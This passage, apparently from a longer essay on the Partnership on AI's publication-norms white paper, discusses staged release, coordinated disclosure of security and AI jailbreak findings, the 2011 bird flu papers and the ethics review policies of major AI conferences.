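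An online interface avoids some of these problems because the laboratory can still limit use after release. Companies now apply several of the options to whole models. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and allowed only restricted access. This resembles the Partnership's advice about trusted recipients, but Google had an earlier example to follow, since OpenAI had already limited access to GPT-2 in 2019.

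### Whom to tell first

Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws that the Partnership studied, show how hard coordinated disclosure can be even in computer security. The flaws could let a program read data it should not have been able to access. They affected virtually every modern computing system, so no single company could fix them. At a 2018 conference session described in TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, Google, Microsoft and Red Hat said one challenge was deciding whom to tell while the flaws were still secret.

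The coordinated disclosure of Meltdown took almost six months and involved dozens of organizations, according to TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*. It nearly went to plan, but outsiders began to speculate, someone released code that demonstrated an attack, and the companies had to rush out the details and patches. So a large group can keep a secret for months, but probably not until the date it chooses.

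The manufacturers in that case were known, and a fix was possible. Realistic fake video has no manufacturer to notify, as the Partnership on AI had pointed out. A researcher could tell people who build detectors, but the Partnership saw two difficulties. Anyone can claim to be building a detector, so someone would have to check those claims, which takes resources and invites accusations of gatekeeping. It is also hard to find the right people without announcing that the dangerous technique exists.

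This objection applies more to new capabilities than to flaws in a particular product. If someone finds a *jailbreak*, a way around an AI model's safeguards, the obvious company to tell is the model's developer. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a formal process for reporting such flaws and other problems with AI systems. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, found that most developers still had no suitable channel for these reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programs. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 with evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, the only reply was automated.

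OpenAI and Anthropic paid for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants had to sign agreements that could silence them indefinitely. In ordinary computer security, researchers typically waited a few months and then published. Anthropic's newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks is closer to that norm. It accepts reports from anyone, allows publication once the timing is agreed, and lets researchers warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure and say their own proposals come from computer security, so there is no reason to credit the white paper.

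### The cryptography findings of 2026

A much larger test came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. It said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so there is no faulty code to repair. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, did not have these weaknesses.

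They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also announced safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The government had gone further and asked the laboratories to pause this research, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Private conversations had been going on since the summer. It was unclear whether all the laboratories paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. Withholding a paper does not prevent theft, because the finding is still on the laboratory's computers.

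The case for delay is stronger here than it was for GPT-2. Guests at the 2019 dinner wanted to know whether a delay would leave time to build defenses. Here the defense already exists, but organizations need time to switch to it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Still, the delay may be short, because the two companies made their discoveries independently and others can probably make them too. The statement acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

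Partial disclosure also caused trouble, because people who heard that a danger existed had to guess what it was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, and the same day it joined other US agencies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

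The companies acted much as the white paper advises for rare, high-risk findings, but they explained their testing as "best practice in cryptography" and did not mention the Partnership. Their conduct is better evidence that AI laboratories can follow security norms when a finding falls within computer security than that the Partnership's advice influenced the companies.

### Safety or trade secrets?

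The Partnership on AI admitted that outsiders find it difficult to tell whether a laboratory is withholding work for safety or to protect valuable technology. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo, for example, looks much the same from outside whether it gives others time to prepare or keeps competitors behind. In what the project page calls a timed release, researchers announce the release date in advance, which commits them to openness. DeepMind's embargo was an internal policy, and the public learned of it and its reported commercial motive from scientists who spoke to a newspaper.

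Even sincere people may be unable to separate the two. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed their independence. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies reasonably feared that evaluators working inside them would carry secrets to rivals. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

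The Partnership suggested that authors disclose their funding more explicitly and report any edits their company made to a paper. These disclosures might reveal that a company softened a paper's conclusion, but not that it blocked a paper from being published.

Outsiders can at least ask whether anyone else received the withheld information and whether the restriction has an end. In the cryptography case, the government was told and the public learned which replacement to adopt, but the companies gave no date for publishing their methods. Keeping the discovery dates private may also hide from competitors how quickly unreleased models are improving. DeepMind's embargo has an end, but its reported purpose was commercial. These questions are most useful when a company says it is withholding information for safety, because a company with a real safety concern will usually want to warn someone.

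### When a review gives false security

The Partnership also worried that people would trust a review too much. Even careful researchers will miss some consequences, and a team that believes it has covered everything may stop looking. The danger is greatest when the review happens only once.

A useful early review can make things worse if it leads laboratories to stop monitoring projects after release. Suppose that 100 projects each contain one serious risk, and that monitoring after release catches 80 of these risks in time, so 20 get through. If an early review finds 70 and monitoring catches the same share of the remaining 30, only six get through. But if the laboratories stop monitoring because every project has passed its review, all 30 get through, ten more than with no review.

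Some problems turn up soon after release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that could help with cyberattacks. The cryptographic weaknesses went unnoticed for much longer, in systems that people trusted because repeated attempts to break them had failed.

But repeated review is expensive, and companies look for ways to spend less on it. WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, carried a report on how Meta reviews product updates, which differ from research papers. Human risk assessors previously had to approve an update before it reached billions of users. Under the new system, an AI identifies the risks and sets requirements, and the product team itself confirms that it has met them. Humans still review some cases, including projects with new risks, but someone must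 first recognize that a risk is new.

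## What conferences and journals are asked to do, and what they have adopted

Conferences and journals see a project late, often after its authors have posted a preprint. They still have leverage, because formal publication helps researchers get jobs, tenure and grants. The Partnership on AI added that conferences and journals have reputations to protect. In June 2020 a large group of researchers protested to the publisher Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university press release had said that Springer would publish it. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and had been rejected.

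### Two reviews with different questions

Recommendation 5 adds a criterion to ordinary peer review. Reviewers judge whether authors have engaged properly with downstream consequences, much as they already judge engagement with earlier literature. They consider the breadth, depth and relevance of the discussion, and a poor one counts against the paper. They should expect more from work that makes a larger contribution or is close to high-stakes applications. The discussion can be a separate statement, supplementary material or passages anywhere in the paper. These reviewers do not decide whether the research is too dangerous to publish.

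Under recommendation 6, experts from several disciplines decide in a separate process what to do with papers that pose a significant risk but are otherwise good enough to accept. They look for a way to publish these papers in some form, for example by redacting a section or giving the code only to vetted people.

One reason for the split is that someone who can check a proof may know little about fraud. The other is that authors would learn to list fewer harms if listing them led reviewers to reject papers. The Partnership therefore warned against judging a paper's risk solely by the author's own account of it.

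The breakthrough version of the face-swapping paper, for example, needs one photograph and works live on a video call. A candid author would discuss live impersonation and test existing detectors, while an author who kept quiet about misuse would mention only film effects.

| | Candid author | Silent author |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review (recommendation 5) | Credit for a thorough discussion | Loses marks; reviewers ask about impersonation |
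| Risk review (recommendation 6) | Panel checks for anything the author missed, then advises restricting the code | Panel works out the risk from the method and gives the same advice |
| A single review that penalizes listed harms | May reject the paper | May accept the paper |

The two-review system treats candid authors better, but authors still have a reason to keep quiet because the panel only sees papers that someone has flagged. If reviewers flag the candid paper 90% of the time and the silent one 40% of the time, and the panel restricts half of what it sees, the candid author faces a 45% chance of restrictions and the silent author 20%. Authors therefore do better by keeping quiet unless peer reviewers mark silence down heavily or flag papers for what the method can do rather than for what the author admits.

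### The bird flu papers

Biology offers a real test of a risk panel. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity is an expert committee that advises the government on research that others might misuse. In 2011 it examined two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills about 60% of those it does infect. Teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had produced versions that could spread between ferrets. The official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) record most of what followed:

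- On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's advice, which was to publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board was unanimous, but its advice was not binding.
- On 20 January 2012 H5N1 researchers agreed to pause some of their work for 60 days.
- On 29 February a senior health official said that the government would ask the board to reconsider, as Waters reported in *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*.
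- On 30 March the board, which now had revised papers, unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.
- On 20 April the government agreed.

Both papers came out without redactions, according to Biosafety Now's *Chilled Virology*, a commentary critical of such research.

The reversal was not necessarily a failure, since the researchers had clarified their results and the board had heard new epidemiological and security information. The majority thought the findings would help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority replied that Fouchier's data would soon make misuse possible, while surveillance systems were not ready to benefit from it. Richards's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that one board member, Michael Osterholm, criticized the process in a letter to the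 National Institutes of Health. Later events have not settled which side was right.

Redaction was supposed to come with a secure way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. The government said in December that it was working on one, and in March the board was still urging it to build one. Without one, redaction would have kept the details from health researchers as well as from terrorists. Recommendation 6's suggestion to share code with vetted people depends on a similar system.

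The case also shows that careful review can be slow. Four months passed between the first announcement and the final decision on two papers. By comparison, NeurIPS (2026) set aside two weeks for its main ethics review period, with up to five papers per reviewer.

The Partnership on AI encouraged the AI community to explore a similar advisory body, preferably before a disaster. The United States had created the biosecurity board in response to the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001. The Partnership noted that a US body could not handle research worldwide, and that because the board reversed its original advice, it was unclear whether anyone would have followed it. Fouchier's work, for example, was done in the Netherlands, where the government was conducting its own review. An AI board would probably be most useful for a handful of very serious cases each year. Unlike conference reviewers,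 it could take months and ask governments for security information.

### How ethics review spread

NeurIPS had put parts of both recommendations into practice before the white paper was published. In 2020 its reviewers could flag papers with possible ethical problems. On 26 March 2021 it announced a checklist of questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, which replaced the compulsory impact statement. The Partnership called this a positive step.

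The clearest sign of the white paper's own influence is a May 2021 editorial in Nature Machine Intelligence, "How to be responsible in AI publication", which cited it. According to Srikumar and colleagues, the journal announced that it would ask for an ethical statement in research that identifies individuals or uses related sensitive data. But Liesbeth Venema, who worked at the journal, was one of the white paper's named contributors, so the journal was partly following advice she had helped to write. The policy is also narrower than recommendation 5, and might not cover the face-swapping paper, which alters faces rather than identifying them.

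In 2021, two language processing conferences, NAACL and EMNLP, encouraged authors to include a section on ethics. Around the same time, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, required authors to acknowledge a code of ethics.

In February 2022 the Partnership on AI, Ada Lovelace Institute and CIFAR held a workshop for conference organizers. Raji told them that reviewers had flagged 300 papers at NeurIPS 2021. Ethics review also covers problems such as missing consent, so that figure does not measure how many papers seemed dangerous. Participants said that reviewers at some conferences had flagged papers by mistake and missed worrying ones. They thought rewards would work better than punishments and suggested prizes for careful ethical reflection. They also wanted conferences to share lists of experts and of problematic datasets.

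In December 2022, Srikumar and colleagues concluded that most conferences and journals had not yet adopted such reviews. They called for more research on what the reviews achieve, more experiments, and regular meetings where organizers could compare results. They also suggested that venues start with voluntary schemes, which give authors less reason to game the process. Their statement that the leading computer vision conferences had yet to adopt such practices was slightly unfair, because CVPR, one of those conferences, already had ethics guidelines in 2022, adapted from those of NeurIPS.

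Most later rules also derive from those of NeurIPS. ECCV, another computer vision conference, traces its 2026 guidelines back through CVPR to NeurIPS 2021. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, the language processing form that EMNLP authors fill in, has the same main source. ICML, a third large machine learning conference, adapted its guidelines from the code of ethics that NeurIPS adopted in April 2023. NeurIPS is the stated source, though the white paper may have helped indirectly, since several people worked on both efforts.

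### The rules in 2026

The main conferences now all have some form of ethics policy, but they ask for different things. The table draws on the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, ICML's *Research Ethics*, the ICLR guidelines for papers due in September 2026, ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* and several CVPR pages.

| Venue | What authors do | How ethics review works |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Complete a checklist and consider negative impacts; no separate section required | Reviewers and area chairs, who oversee them, can flag papers; ethics reviewers comment |
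| ICML | Make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly tied to the work | Reviewers flag papers under set categories, including inappropriate applications |
| ICLR | Acknowledge the code of ethics; an ethics statement is optional | Reviewers may raise possible violations |
| ACL Rolling Review | Complete a checklist and discuss societal impacts | Ethics reviewers look for an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms |
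| CVPR | Report computing use; organizers urge authors to consult the ethics guidelines | Reviewers can flag papers; an ethics committee advises |

NeurIPS explicitly allows its program chairs, who run the selection, to reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science. Its ethics reviewers cannot reject papers. NeurIPS describes rejections on ethical grounds as rare responses to gross violations and says it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The ICML page and the ICLR guidelines contain no comparable rule.

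NeurIPS also comes close to recommendation 5 by instructing reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative impacts. If a paper fails to discuss how others could misuse its method, the conference can ask for a revision or reject it. Authors should also state whether their work could help with fraud or with impersonating public figures, so an author who published a face-swapping method without mentioning these risks would be breaking the rules. However, NeurIPS no longer gives authors the extra pages for this discussion that it gave in 2020.

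ICML is more lenient and doesn't require authors to fully address risks from speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods. This spares theorists from inventing scenarios, but the Partnership wanted every author to practice thinking about risks, and the exception excuses some of the people who most need that practice.

CVPR has adopted one item from recommendation 1 by requiring a report on computing use with every paper. However, it shows the figures only to program chairs and does not use them in peer review. Readers therefore cannot use them to estimate what a misuser would have to spend unless the authors also include them in the paper.

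Few conferences have published counts. The most detailed come from ICLR, whose program chairs went through 190 flagged papers in 2023. The ethics committee discussed at least 20 of them in detail, and five authors or teams had to address its concerns before final acceptance. ICLR accepted the others after the authors clarified matters, or rejected them on technical merit, so apparently no paper was rejected on ethics alone. The chairs handled cases themselves when a model might be biased but had not been deployed and there was no immediate harm. Downstream harm is rarely immediate, so this rule probably kept some of the cases that interested the Partnership from reaching the committee.

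Conferences have done much less about the second half of recommendation 6, finding a safer way to publish, and some of their other rules work against it. ICLR keeps submissions online after the authors withdraw them. ICML publishes the original manuscript of every accepted paper alongside the final version, for accountability. If an ICML panel persuaded the face-swapping team to redact a section, the conference would have to make an exception to avoid publishing the unredacted text itself. Restrictions on code and trained models are more realistic, and the NeurIPS code of ethics calls for safeguards when authors release high-risk models.

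### Who will do the reviewing?

AI conferences already struggle to find enough reviewers. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers because the growth in submissions has strained its system. If each ethics reviewer took five papers, the 300 papers flagged at NeurIPS 2021 would need 60 reviewers, even with only one reviewer per paper.

The Partnership on AI acknowledged this burden and proposed a database of experts from AI, ethics and other fields. The database would help organizers find experts but would not free up time for them to review. The Partnership noted that reviewers are usually unpaid, and that experts from outside AI may not have employers who count reviewing as part of their job.

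Conferences could save more work by improving the flags. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, a huge majority of flagged papers arrive without a justification, and reviewers wrongly flag many others only because a section is missing. ICLR also reduced the work in 2023 by giving priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. A long ethics review is of little use for a paper that the conference will reject anyway.

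### Box-ticking

The Partnership on AI expected that badly designed rules would annoy researchers and make them more skeptical of good ones. The flaws it listed were slow decisions, missing examples, unclear reasoning and requirements that authors can satisfy without thinking. Its main remedy was guidance with sample statements for each venue.

More than half of authors dismissed the question about risks on the EMNLP forms, which suggests that this worry was justified. Reviewers also treat their forms as a formality. ACL Rolling Review complains that many write "N/A" or even "No ethical concerns" in the field where they should explain an ethics flag.

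Participants in the 2022 workshop recommended combining checklists with open-ended statements. A checklist helps people get started but can lead them to overlook anything it doesn't mention. Combining the two seems sensible, although the NeurIPS statements of 2020 were open-ended and many still lacked substance. Asking reviewers to write one sentence on what could go wrong and for whom might do more than another form for authors, because someone other than the author would have to think about the paper's possible harms.

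### Free inquiry

Some researchers fear that ethics review will push them towards work with obvious social benefits. The Partnership on AI agreed that this would be a loss, because much useful technology came from basic research with no evident application. It also admitted that reviewers might misunderstand harmless work and reject it. In response, it said that restrictions on publication should be rare.

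So far, there is little published evidence that ethics requirements restrict research. Conferences mostly ask researchers to discuss risks, and at ICLR in 2023 only five of 190 flagged papers had to make changes as a condition of acceptance. But these figures leave out researchers who avoided a topic because they expected trouble, and nobody has measured how many did. A survey of abandoned projects would be more informative than another count of rejections.

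### Whose values?

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as harmful and how much risk is acceptable. Laws and customs differ between countries, people based in richer countries dominate AI conferences, and authors who are not native English speakers may struggle to express subtle ethical points. The Partnership on AI replied that peer review already works although reviewers often disagree about quality. It suggested having more discussion at conferences and using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as common ground.

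Human rights are a good guide to what harms reviewers should look for, such as surveillance of a minority. They are less helpful in deciding how likely a harm must be before a conference restricts a paper. The biosecurity board's members split 12 to 6 even though they had the same two manuscripts and briefings.

ACL Rolling Review instead asks whether a paper increases the risk of harm beyond the field's current norms. Reviewers can apply this test more consistently than their personal values, but a field can get used to a harm. If face-swapping papers become routine, each new one will fall within the norms, even if the public would object to all of them.
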